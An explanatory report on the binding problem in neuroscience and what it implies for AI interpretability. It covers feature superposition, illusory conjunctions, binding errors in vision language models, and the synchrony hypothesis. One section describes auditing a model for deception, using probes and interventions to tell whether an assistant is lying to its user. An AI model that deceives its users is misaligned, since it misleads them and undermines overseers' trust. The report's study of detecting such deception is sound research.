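# What the neuroscience binding problem debates can teach AI interpretability

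## What the binding problem is

The binding problem is the question of how a system represents which features belong to the same object, person or role. A feature is any property the system can represent, such as red, square or "is a nurse". Someone who looks at a picture of a red square next to a blue circle registers two colours and two shapes, and also that the red goes with the square and the blue with the circle. A brain that registered only the four features could not tell this picture from one of a blue square and a red circle.

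Brains mostly pair features with the right objects, and neuroscientists have argued for decades over how they do it. The same question now arises about artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language and image models. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what these networks represent, often describe a network's internal state as a collection of active features, but such a collection doesn't specify which features belong to the same object. The problem also extends beyond vision. In *The Binding Problem 2.0*, Yu and Lau (2023) imagine a person who sees a yellow cat, hears a companion say it is naughty, and has to attribute both properties to the same animal.

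A conjunction is a combination of features in one object, such as a red square. A binding error is a report that gives one object a feature of another object that is present. People make these errors when they see the objects only briefly.

### Why adding features loses the pairing

Suppose a system stores each feature as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and represents a scene by adding up the vectors for everything in it. The red square and blue circle come to

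(red + square) + (blue + circle) = red + square + blue + circle

and the scene with the colours exchanged comes to

(blue + square) + (red + circle) = red + square + blue + circle.

The two scenes produce the same vector, so no later stage of processing can recover the pairing from it, however large or well trained that stage is.

*From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) illustrates the binding problem with an imaginary network of six neurons. Two respond to shape (triangle or square), two to colour (yellow or blue) and two to position (upper or lower). A single object activates three neurons, which are enough to identify it. A yellow triangle above a blue square activates all six, but so do three other scenes, because the upper object could have either colour and either shape, with the lower object having the remaining colour and shape.

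Multiplication keeps the pairing. Write red⊗square for the table of numbers whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of "red" times the *j*-th number of "square". The two scenes are now

red⊗square + blue⊗circle

and

blue⊗square + red⊗circle.

Subtracting the second scene's table from the first gives (red − blue)⊗(square − circle), which is zero only if the two colours have the same vector or the two shapes do. For example, with red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1), the first table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the shape vectors have length one and are at right angles, the system can also look up a shape's colour, since multiplying the first table by "square" gives "red". The tables get large, however. A colour and a shape of 100 numbers each need a table of 10,000 numbers, and adding a position of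 100 numbers raises that to a million.

Other methods of binding take fewer resources. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys the proposals and covers tensor products alongside two other classes, one based on matrices and one on references between positions in a text. In the matrix version, the system transforms each object's features by that object's own matrix before adding them, which gives A(red + square) + B(blue + circle). The matrices act like two labelled slots, so exchanging the colours changes the total. In a scene of two objects, even weighting one object's features more heavily would be enough, because 2·red + 2·square + blue + circle is a different vector from 2·blue + 2·square + red + circle. The arithmetic proves that adding features without marking which object they belong to is not enough, but it takes experiments to find out which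 remedy a given brain or network uses.

### Four problems under one name

The computer scientist Jerome Feldman (2012) identified at least four distinct problems called "binding": general coordination, visual feature binding, variable binding and the subjective unity of perception. Each requires the brain to do something different, and he thought that confusing them had partly obscured the progress on each.

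General coordination, the loosest of the four problems, concerns how circuits spread across the brain work together at all. Visual feature binding is the problem of matching each colour to the right shape, as with the red square and the blue circle. It looks pressing in the brain because different visual areas specialise. Feldman (2024), in *Evolution, perception, and the mind*, gives the example of area V4, which encodes colour, and area MT, which encodes motion. Feldman thinks the time and place at which features occur can explain simple cases. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, likewise expected a fairly straightforward solution for features at a single location, since the visual cortex is laid out as a map, which ties each feature to a location. They thought it harder to explain how the brain joins the parts of one object across space, especially when another object covers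 some of them.

Variable binding concerns which item fills which role. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so a reader has to work out who loves whom. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10²⁰ possible sentences of 20 words or fewer. The universe is only about 10¹⁸ seconds old, so nobody can have stored more than a tiny fraction of those sentences. Yet people can read almost any of them and answer questions about who did what to whom, so the binding mechanism has to work on new combinations.

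The problem of the subjective unity of perception is to explain why a person experiences one visual world instead of a colour here and a shape there. Feldman regards it as unsolved. The rest of this report covers visual feature binding and variable binding, which researchers have tested in artificial networks. Evidence on these two problems doesn't settle the question about experience, because the experiments check whether a system reports or acts on the right pairing. A spreadsheet with one column for shapes and one for colours would pass, though hardly anyone thinks a spreadsheet experiences anything. Conversely, a person who glances at a display and reports a red circle that was not there has the pairing wrong but may still experience one coherent scene.

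Philosophers and consciousness researchers make a similar distinction. Revonsuo, in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, separates formulations of the problem that don't mention consciousness from those that directly concern experience. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* classes the perceptual and cognitive versions as functional and treats unified experience as a further question. *Disambiguation, binding, and the unity of visual consciousness* argues that synchronised firing and attention might well determine which features belong to which object, but that it is hard to see how either could fully explain why the features appear unified in consciousness.

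### The early history

The standard example of the binding problem comes from the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) set out the theory of the perceptron, an early neural network that he regarded as "first and foremost a brain model". Christoph von der Malsburg retells the example in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. One neuron responds to a triangle anywhere in the visual field, a second to a square anywhere, a third to anything in the upper half and a fourth to anything in the lower half. An output neuron is meant to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires whenever the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If a triangle appears in the upper half and a square in the lower half, all four neurons fire, and the output neuron fires too, even though the square is in the lower half.

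Von der Malsburg calls this merging of several objects' features into one indistinct whole the "superposition catastrophe". (Interpretability researchers use "superposition" differently, to mean that a network packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions.) He notes that the word "binding" came from logic and rule-based computing, where binding a variable means giving it a value.

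Two ideas about how the brain solves the binding problem took shape around 1980. That year, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that the visual system first codes colour, orientation and other features separately, and that focused attention then joins the features found at one place. The other idea was that neurons might fire at the same moments to show that their features belong together. According to von der Malsburg's *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), Legéndy mentioned this idea in 1970 and Peter Milner in 1974, before von der Malsburg stated it in full in 1981. By the same account, theorists and experimenters largely ignored it for many years, even after the first evidence of synchronised firing appeared.

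Most current answers to the binding problem fall into three families. A conjunctive code has a separate unit or direction for each combination of features, so a "red square" cell does not respond to red circles. A marking scheme reuses the same feature units for every object and adds a shared tag, such as common timing or a common label, to features of the same object. A serial scheme processes objects one at a time, so the features selected at any moment all belong to one object.

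The field has not settled on one version of the binding problem. At a Vision Sciences Society symposium in May 2026, the organisers still allowed that there may be several binding problems, and wanted to establish when different subfields are discussing the same one (Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik, 2026, *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*). They also described deep neural networks as "model organisms" for testing ideas about vision, which roughly returns the subject to artificial neural networks, where Rosenblatt had placed it.

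### Firing rates and tuning

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. To find out what a neuron in the visual system responds to, an experimenter places a fine electrode next to it, shows the animal many stimuli and counts the spikes for each. If the neuron fires most for vertical lines and progressively less as the line tilts, it is tuned to vertical. It usually responds this way only to lines in one patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Functional MRI and EEG are coarser methods that work from outside the skull. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons, and EEG measures voltages on the scalp.

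Binding looked like a special difficulty because of how neurons are tuned. A high firing rate in a neuron tuned to red is evidence of red in its receptive field, but it doesn't indicate which shape is red. As Shadlen and Movshon reconstruct the reasoning, each neuron needs to carry two signals, one for how well the stimulus suits it and one for which object the stimulus belongs to. The firing rate already carries the first, so von der Malsburg assigned the second to the timing of the spikes. Shadlen and Movshon doubted that cortical neurons could read such a signal.

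Single neurons also rarely represent something on their own. In population coding, which Velik describes with the example of faces, a pattern of activity over many cells represents each face, and no cell stands for a particular one. The firing rates of a thousand neurons at one moment are again a vector, with a thousand numbers, and two faces shown together raise the same difficulty as two coloured shapes.

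### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector. Vision language models also turn patches of an image into vectors, which the network handles in much the same way. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

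Attention heads move information between positions. In the phrase "the red square", a head can copy information from "red" into the vector at "square". The name "attention" can mislead, because in psychology it means selecting one object or place for further processing, whereas a transformer runs many heads in parallel at every position, and none of them has to single out an object.

Many interpretability researchers assume that a residual stream vector *x* is approximately a weighted sum of feature vectors,

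x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where most of the weights are zero and the feature vectors stand nearly at right angles to each other. A researcher can then estimate how active feature *i* is by taking the inner product of *x* with *vᵢ*. Wattenberg and Viégas accept that growing evidence supports this picture and ask whether it can be complete. On their example, a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck would get the same sum.

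A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so it doesn't have to combine all the features into one sum. If it copies "red" to the position of "square" and "blue" to the position of "circle", the pairs stay separate. Binding becomes difficult again when one position has to hold facts about several things, or when the model must find the right earlier position to answer a question such as which shape was red.

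### Who is lying?

An audit examines a model's internals or behaviour to find out what it represents, believes or aims at. Some auditing tools, such as sparse autoencoders, turn an internal vector into a list of active features. If the list from one point in a conversation contains "lie", "user" and "assistant", the assistant may be deceiving the user, the user may be lying to the assistant, or the assistant may be explaining to the user how to spot someone else's lie. The list fits all three cases, but only the first calls for alarm. Adding more features to the autoencoder's dictionary would not help unless some of them represented who is lying to whom.

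An auditor can look for the pairing with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs). The auditor collects activations from conversations in which the assistant lies and others in which it doesn't, trains the probe to separate them, and measures its accuracy on conversations it has not seen. But if the assistant tells every lie in the data, a probe that detects only whether a lie is present will score perfectly. The data must therefore include conversations in which the user lies instead, so that the features stay the same and only the pairing changes.

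If the probe passes, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Van der Velde and de Kamps make a similar point about neurons by describing an office building at night. Someone on the pavement sees lights in rooms 1, 6 and 8 and concludes that the people there are working together, but a person in room 6 cannot see the other windows. Similarly, an experimenter may see two neurons fire together, but they have no joint effect unless their signals also arrive together at the neuron that must respond. A probe, like the observer on the pavement, can combine signals that the network itself may never combine.

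An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter changes or swaps activations while the network runs and checks whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the lying example, one could take two conversations that differ only in who lies, copy the part of the activation that supposedly carries the pairing from one run into the other, and ask the model who lied. If that answer switched and the model's other answers stayed the same, it would be good evidence that the model relies on that part.

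Probes and interventions can disagree, and Wattenberg and Viégas show how with a hypothetical layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁.

If *v* is the feature vector for toxic content, toxicity can now appear along *v*, when the current token is toxic, or along *Av*, when the previous one was. A probe trained on examples that end in a harmless word may learn *Av* alone. Subtracting *Av* from the activations could then barely reduce the output's toxicity, because the next word may depend mostly on *v*. This example is invented, but the paper cites several reports of real networks in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it.

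Like interpretability researchers, neuroscientists can decode information from a system without knowing whether the system uses it, but they have far less control over what they study. They can stimulate or silence groups of neurons, but they can't copy the complete state of one brain into another, or rerun the same brain on the same input with a single value changed. Researchers routinely do both with transformers.

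## Binding errors in people and in vision language models

Much of the evidence on binding in people comes from their mistakes, which psychologists looked for because a theory predicted them. Treisman and Gelade set out that theory in *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). They proposed that the visual system first codes features separately and that psychological attention then joins them. The separate coding happens automatically and across the whole scene at once, producing something like a set of maps, one showing where there is red and another where there are vertical lines. But attention can settle on only one place at a time.

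If attention cannot reach each object in turn, the visual system detects the objects' features without joining them, and the features may combine wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, expected such errors when a display is brief or holds too much, or when another task has priority. The errors should reuse features that are in the display, which is a more specific prediction than a general decline in performance under pressure.

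The theory also implies that people can detect an unattended feature without knowing where it is. Treisman and Gelade asked people which of two targets had appeared, and where. Some targets differed from the other items in a single feature, and others only in a conjunction of features. When people placed the target far from its true position, they still identified 68% of the single-feature targets but only 50% of the conjunction targets, which is chance.

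### The digits-and-letters experiment

*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of Treisman and Schmidt's main experiments. People briefly saw three coloured letters in a row, with a black digit at each end. They had to report the digits first and then say whether a target, such as a red N, had been among the letters. The digit task kept them from concentrating on any one letter.

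When the target, a red N, was present, people reported it 68% of the time. The trials without it are the informative ones, and they used two kinds of display. A "conjunction display" might contain a green N, a red X and a blue S, so someone who combined the X's red with the N would see the target. A "feature display" might contain a green N, a brown X and a blue S, with no red, so people could report a red N only by misperceiving a colour or guessing. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of conjunction displays and 22% of feature displays. The 22% estimates how often misperception and guessing cause false alarms, and the additional 13 percentage points on conjunction displays are the evidence that people combined features wrongly.

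People asked to look for a red N may say yes because they noticed some red and an N, without combining the two. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this possibility with a task that had no target. People saw five coloured letters and judged whether any two matched in both shape and colour. The number of ways a wrong combination could create a match predicted performance, independently of how many features matched overall.

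Prinzmetal's own experiment gives another reason to doubt that people merely tally features. He showed two rows of circles for about 80 milliseconds, with a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another, and asked whether the display contained a plus sign. People wrongly reported a plus on 22% of trials when the lines were in the same row and 15% when they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. A tally of features would be the same for both arrangements. When both lines had the same orientation and could not make a plus, people still reported one on 7% of same-row trials and 5% of different-row trials. Five of the twelve participants also remarked, unprompted, that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines, so people seem to have seen at least some of the pluses they wrongly reported.

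### Guessing, memory and poor localisation

*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) explains the correction for guessing that experiments need when they ask people to name a colour. Each display contained a target letter and a distractor letter in different colours, drawn from a set of four. Someone who recognises the target letter but not its colour will guess correctly a quarter of the time, name the distractor's colour a quarter of the time, and name one of the two absent colours half of the time. Guessing therefore produces half as many distractor-colour errors as absent-colour errors. If a participant names an absent colour on 40 trials, guessing accounts for about 20 reports of the distractor's colour, and only the reports beyond those 20 count as illusory conjunctions.

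The correction assumes that people guess among all four colours. Someone who noticed pink and blue, but not which letter had which, would guess between those two. Half of these guesses would look like illusory conjunctions, even though the person never saw a wrong pairing.

Other objections concern the role of attention. In a related experiment, Treisman and Schmidt found that the excess of wrong combinations disappeared when people no longer had to report the digits, and they took this as support for the theory. But Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the two conditions also differed in exposure time, in how soon people reported the letters, and in how sure they were where to look. Perhaps people saw the letters correctly and mixed up the colours in memory while reporting the digits.

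Henderson and McClelland tested the memory explanation. When participants reported the letter before the digits, the illusory conjunctions disappeared, but the new order may have led participants to pay less attention to the digits. In a later experiment, participants learned which to report first only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first reduced the illusory conjunctions but didn't eliminate them, so memory explains some of these errors but probably not all.

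Poor localisation is a more serious problem for much of this literature. Away from the centre of gaze, nearby objects interfere with each other's perception, an effect called crowding. Objects crowd a target when they are within roughly half the target's distance from the centre of gaze. Henderson and McClelland argue that most published illusory conjunctions occurred between objects within that range. These errors also occur at long exposures and without a second task, so they may reveal more about the coarseness of peripheral vision than about attention. Crowding can't explain errors between widely separated letters, some on opposite sides of the centre of gaze. But such errors are harder to produce, and experimenters have typically needed a second task, a short exposure and a mask (a pattern shown straight after the display to interrupt its processing).

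Several of Henderson and McClelland's early experiments met the conditions the theory calls for and still found no illusory conjunctions. Their experiments produced the errors reliably only when they closely copied an earlier study by Cohen and Ivry, and even then the pattern did not fit the theory well. The errors depended on whether the target letter lay just inside a digit, on the side towards the centre of gaze, and the distractor's position hardly mattered. If attention makes the features inside its spotlight available for wrong combinations, the errors should instead depend on both letters lying in the attended region between the digits. Henderson and McClelland suggest that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" that weakens the processing of a letter next to it, and that colour from elsewhere in the display then gets into what the person sees.

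The basic finding holds despite these objections, since people do attribute one object's features to another more often than guessing predicts. The claim that overloaded attention causes these errors has weaker support.

### Feature triplets in vision language models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, were the first to apply this work systematically to VLMs. They tested whether models fail whenever an image contains many objects, or mainly when the objects share features. They used GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all four.

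Visual search can separate these possibilities. When the target was a green circle among red circles, colour alone distinguished it, and the models made no errors with 4 to 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the models were correct about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. A large number of objects evidently did not cause errors by itself.

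For a finer measure, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. If no two objects in a scene are identical, the number of triplets is

T = Σ (cᵢ − 1)(sᵢ − 1),

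where the sum runs over all objects, cᵢ is the number of objects with the same colour as object *i* (including itself), and sᵢ is the number with the same shape. In the example only the green triangle shares its colour with one object and its shape with another, so T = 1. Adding a yellow square gives the yellow triangle the same position between two neighbours, and T rises to 2.

The models had to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues scored each list by its edit distance, the number of changes needed to match the true description. In both flat drawings and three-dimensional scenes, errors increased with the number of triplets. Four text-to-image models, which had to draw scenes from descriptions, showed the same trend. Errors also increased with the number of objects.

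The triplet count is only a rough guide to binding difficulty. A red square and a blue circle form no triplet, although a model could still exchange their colours. A scene with all four combinations of two colours and two shapes has four triplets, but every wrong combination they could produce is an object already in the scene. Edit distance counts exchanged features, omitted objects and misread colours together. The results therefore fit a binding failure, but they don't provide a rate of binding errors to compare with Treisman and Schmidt's 13 points.

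In the counting task, the models were very accurate with up to five objects and much less accurate with six or more. People who estimate a number at a glance have a similar limit of about four to six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar representations. Interference may be the cause, but swapping the colours of identical objects changes nothing, so the errors with identical objects must come from losing track of separate objects rather than from pairing colours with the wrong shapes.

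In the analogy task, models saw a source pair of objects and two target pairs, and had to choose the target pair with the same relations as the source, such as "same shape, different colour". Presenting each pair as a separate image raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at naming all the objects' features from 85% to 100%. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60% on the analogies. It named all the features perfectly in both conditions, so its difficulty was probably with the reasoning. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a model combining features from different objects. Asked to describe one cell in a grid of patterns, a VLM reported "a triangle with an X inside", which combined the contents of two neighbouring cells. Cutting the grid into separate images made such errors much rarer.

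### What newer models still get wrong

Since 2024, researchers have looked inside VLMs for the source of these errors. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traces them to failures in a mechanism that tracks objects by location. For *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a search task in which some distractors shared a feature with the target and others shared none. The model's attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature.

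A common remedy is to fine-tune models on "hard negatives", wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) examines what models learn from this, using 2,860 multiple-choice questions. When a question asks for an object's colour, one wrong option is the colour of another object in the image and the other is an unrelated colour. These two options allow a comparison much like Treisman and Schmidt's.

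Chodavarapu also asked the questions with a plain gray image in place of the picture. On colour questions, three models' scores fell by 22 to 39 percentage points, so they had been using the picture. But six models scored between 66% and 95% without the picture on 500 questions such as whether the man was wearing the pants or the pants were wearing the man. They could answer these from general knowledge, so a high score is not evidence that they bound the right roles in the image.

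The gray image also showed that one gain from fine-tuning was misleading. The model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 41% to 47% on the benchmark's spatial questions, but after training it scored 48% on them with the gray image, so it had apparently learned cues in the wording. On spatial questions from an independent benchmark, the gains did depend on seeing the image, and they ranged from 3 points for LLaVA-1.5 to 23 points for LLaVA-NeXT. The models were mostly older ones with seven or eight billion parameters, so the study's accuracy figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

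*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word, which requires matching colours to letters. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four similar ones and gave credit for a family only if the model answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries. By that standard, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the top five averaged 85.8%.

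Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Models also repeatedly made errors when objects were partly hidden or overlapping. The newest models still make these mistakes, though rarely on any given try.

The frequency of binding errors in these models is unknown because the study has no separate category for them. If a model gives the wrong colour for a letter in the neon sign, it may have used the next letter's colour, misperceived the colour, or picked the wrong letter. The error rates also don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly.

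### Scoring a pair of images

A test can measure binding errors directly by using pairs of images that contain the same colours and shapes but combine them differently. For example, image A shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and image B shows a blue square on the left and a red circle on the right. The prompt asks for the colour of the square and offers six colours. Answers for image A are scored as follows.

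| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Red | Correct |
| Blue | Exchange (the circle's colour) |
| Green, yellow, orange or purple | Absent feature |
| No colour, or "there is no square" | Omission |

A model might answer 1,000 such questions with 900 correct answers, 60 exchanges, 24 absent features and 16 omissions. If it picked its wrong colours at random, it would have one colour from the image and four absent ones to choose from, so we would expect about 6 exchanges alongside the 24 absent features. The other 54 exchanges need a different explanation. The model may have registered red and blue but not which one belonged to the square. It would then guess correctly half the time, so the 54 exchanges would imply about 108 questions on which it lacked the pairing, including about 54 that it answered correctly by luck.

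The model could instead represent a definite but wrong pairing. Asking the same question repeatedly helps distinguish these cases, since the answers should vary between red and blue if the model lacks the pairing, and stay blue if the pairing is wrong. A model might also answer "blue" every time because it calls every square blue, which image B would reveal. Such a model gets image B right and image A wrong, so it scores 50% without binding anything. The share of pairs with both images correct is a better measure than plain accuracy because this model would score zero on it.

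The test needs two further controls: single-object images, to check whether the model can name the colours and shapes at all, and mirrored versions of each pair, so that the square isn't always on the left. It also needs many different pairs. Kelly and colleagues found that in most of the question families that the leading models failed, only one of the four questions caused errors, often the same one for models from different companies. A few pairs could therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is.

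### Substitutes for a brief glance

People would almost never fail this test if they could look at the images for as long as they liked, so experimenters provoke errors by limiting viewing time and dividing attention. In Henderson and McClelland's experiments, two digits that people had to report first appeared 47 milliseconds before the letters, and after a short exposure a field of coloured squares masked them all. These restrictions have no direct equivalent in a VLM. The vectors for the image patches remain available while the model writes its answer, so there is no fading impression for a mask to interrupt. Asking the model to report two digits first need not divide its attention either, because its attention heads work in parallel.

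Campbell and colleagues compare their models to people who have to respond quickly, but for the search task they prompted the models to describe every shape before answering, which is more like letting a person inspect the objects one by one. Making the model answer immediately, with no intermediate text, is closer to showing a person the display briefly. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained some models to answer immediately and others to point to each object first, and only the pointing models did well on displays unlike those in their training.

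Lowering a model's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning text it generates before answering, appears to be a weaker substitute. Kelly and colleagues compared low effort with the highest setting they tested for each model. On average, the higher setting raised the share of question families that models answered reliably by 30 percentage points for logical deduction, but by only 5 for identifying colours and 2 for counting objects. Extra text may not help much if the model has already misread the image.

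Experimenters can also make the task harder by changing the image. Adding objects that share features with the target creates more opportunities for wrong combinations while leaving each object easy to see. Shrinking or blurring the image is riskier, because it hides the features themselves. Experimenters can check any such method with Treisman and Schmidt's comparison. If exchanges increase much more than absent-feature errors, the method is probably interfering with binding, but if both increase together, it may only be making the image hard to see. The right difficulty will differ between models, as it does between people. Prinzmetal adjusted the exposure time to keep his participants at about 85% correct, and a tester could similarly add objects until a model makes enough errors to classify.

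## Synchronous firing and the evidence against it

Binding errors show that the visual system can lose track of which features belong together, but not how it normally keeps track. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) proposed that it does so through synchronous firing. He proposed this because he thought conventional brain theory had no way to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object.

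On this proposal, when someone looks at a red square and a blue circle, the "red" and "square" neurons fire within a few milliseconds of each other. The "blue" and "circle" neurons fire together slightly later, and the two groups keep alternating. If the shapes swap colours, the same neurons fire at the same rates, but "red" now fires with "circle".

The timing also has to affect what the brain does next. Von der Malsburg suggested that synapses, the connections between neurons, switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, depending on whether the cells on either side fire together. Signals could then pass between the cells for "red" and "square", but not between those for "red" and "circle", until the grouping changed.

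Binding features by synchrony takes far fewer neurons than having a separate neuron for every combination. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, it needs 30 neurons, one for each feature, instead of 1,000. It also works for combinations a person has never encountered, and it can represent several objects at once without mixing up their features, as long as the neurons for different objects fire at different times.

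### Recordings from cats

Gray, König and colleagues (1989) supplied the first influential evidence in *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization*. They recorded from anaesthetised cats in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Neurons there fired in a rhythm of 40 to 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and neurons in separate parts of V1 could follow the same rhythm with no delay between them on average. Neuroscientists call rhythms of roughly 30 to 80 Hz gamma oscillations.

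Experimenters measure synchrony between two neurons by counting how often one fires 1 millisecond (ms) after each spike of the other, 2 ms after, 1 ms before and so on. A peak at zero delay means the two tend to fire together. In the comparison that made the hypothesis famous, the recording sites were about 7 mm apart, and synchrony was stronger the more the display looked like a single object. The peak was largest when one long bar of light covered both receptive fields, smaller when a separate but similar bar covered each, and smallest when the two bars moved in opposite directions.

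Further support came largely from the laboratory of Wolf Singer, who co-authored that study. Roelfsema's *Solving the binding problem* (2023) reviews the main results. In one experiment on cats, neurons synchronised more when they responded to features of the same surface than when they responded to different surfaces. In another, each eye saw a different image, which makes perception alternate between the two. Synchrony was stronger among neurons that responded to the dominant image. Other laboratories found that gamma oscillations increase when an animal attends to a stimulus. Roelfsema co-authored the two-image study but now thinks synchrony has nothing to do with binding.

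### Writing and reading a timing code

Shadlen and Movshon made the most detailed early case against the hypothesis. They first objected that it explains how neurons might signal a grouping but not how the brain computes it. In a pile of overlapping arrows, contours that line up and have the same colour may belong to different arrows, while contours at an angle to each other may belong to the same one. A V1 neuron's receptive field is too small to contain the information needed to group them correctly. Doing so probably requires knowledge of which surface lies in front, and perhaps memories of similar objects.

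The information needed to group features is available only in higher areas of the cortex. Evidence from brain injuries supports this. People with damage to both parietal lobes can lose the ability to see a scene as a whole, whereas damage to earlier visual areas doesn't seem to cause problems specific to binding. But if higher areas compute the grouping, they already represent the result, and there is no obvious reason to send it back to V1. The known feedback connections also seem too coarse to reach exactly the right V1 neurons.

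A timing code also needs something to read it. A neuron that fires only when "red" and "square" fire together is a red-square detector, and the hypothesis was meant to make such detectors unnecessary. Shadlen and Movshon considered the alternative that synchrony changes the firing rates of a whole population of neurons. The population's output would then carry no timing tags, so the binding problem would recur at the next stage.

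The reader would also have to distinguish meaningful synchrony from coincidence. Shadlen and Movshon imagine a neuron with only ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. Together they produce 100 spikes a second, or an average of half a spike in 5 ms. After any one spike, the probability that at least three more arrive within 5 ms is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014.

A neuron that fires only when four spikes arrive this close together would fire by chance about once a second, which is rare enough for its spikes to be informative. But a real cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 inputs. If just 1,000 of them fired 10 times a second, about 50 spikes would arrive every 5 ms, and the neuron could not distinguish the few that signaled binding.

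A narrower window would help, and von der Malsburg originally suggested about 3 ms. But experiments typically found synchrony within 10 to 20 ms, and Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons can respond selectively to coincidences as precise as a millisecond. Wide windows also limit how many objects synchrony can represent at once. A 40 Hz rhythm repeats every 25 ms, so if spikes within 5 to 10 ms of each other count as synchronous, one cycle can hold only two to five groups.

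Events in the world also make neurons fire in synchrony. A flash makes many neurons fire within a few milliseconds of each other, and the brain would have to distinguish this from the synchrony that marks an object. Psychologists have tried to disrupt grouping by changing when different parts of a display appear. In one study, people had to find regions marked out by the orientation of lines, and the timing made no detectable difference. Shadlen and Movshon accept that people can group features by timing when a display offers no other cue, but they regard timing as one more visible property, like colour, that the brain can use or ignore.

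### What the early recordings measured

According to Shadlen and Movshon, Gray and colleagues reported the full pattern in their famous cat result for only two pairs of sites out of a much larger number studied. The displays also differed in more than the number of objects. Synchrony falls with distance, but a long bar activates the neurons between the two sites, which could link the sites through a chain of neighbours, while two separate bars leave those neurons inactive. When the bars moved in opposite directions, the responses were less rhythmic and the receptive fields may have been less well aligned with the bars' paths. Either difference would reduce the correlation peak.

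Many single objects also have edges that differ in orientation or direction of motion, as the arrows do. Perceiving such an object requires binding its edges together, but the cat neurons showed little or no synchrony under those conditions.

Peaks at zero delay can also arise when individual spikes aren't coordinated. Two neurons may share an input, or both may become more excitable for a few seconds. Small eye movements shift the stimulus for both at once. To correct for the stimulus, experimenters usually pair one neuron's spikes on one trial with the other's on a different trial, then subtract the peak that remains. This removes the effects that the stimulus has on every trial, but not the fluctuations that the two neurons share only within a trial.

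Laboratories disagreed about how common the rhythm was. Singer's group and a few others found it in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories found it in 2% to 5%. Since neurons more than about 2 mm apart rarely synchronised without such a rhythm, the lower figures would make long-distance synchrony too rare to explain binding, which people do all the time.

Most of the animals made no judgments about what they saw, so the experimenters had to assume that the animals saw a display as one object or two. A later study found similar effects in awake monkeys, which removed the worry that anaesthesia had caused the effects, but these monkeys didn't report any grouping either. In the two-image study with cats, the researchers measured perception and synchrony in separate sessions and with different stimuli, so they couldn't show that the two changed together.

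### Same curve or different curves?

Shadlen and Movshon described an experiment that would meet many of these objections. A monkey looks at overlapping arrows, one of which lights up briefly at one end, and has to move its eyes to the other end of the same arrow. The experimenter records from two neurons and arranges the display so that their receptive fields fall on the same arrow in some trials and on different arrows in others. If synchrony marks objects, it should be stronger when both fields fall on the same arrow, and it should predict the monkey's mistakes.

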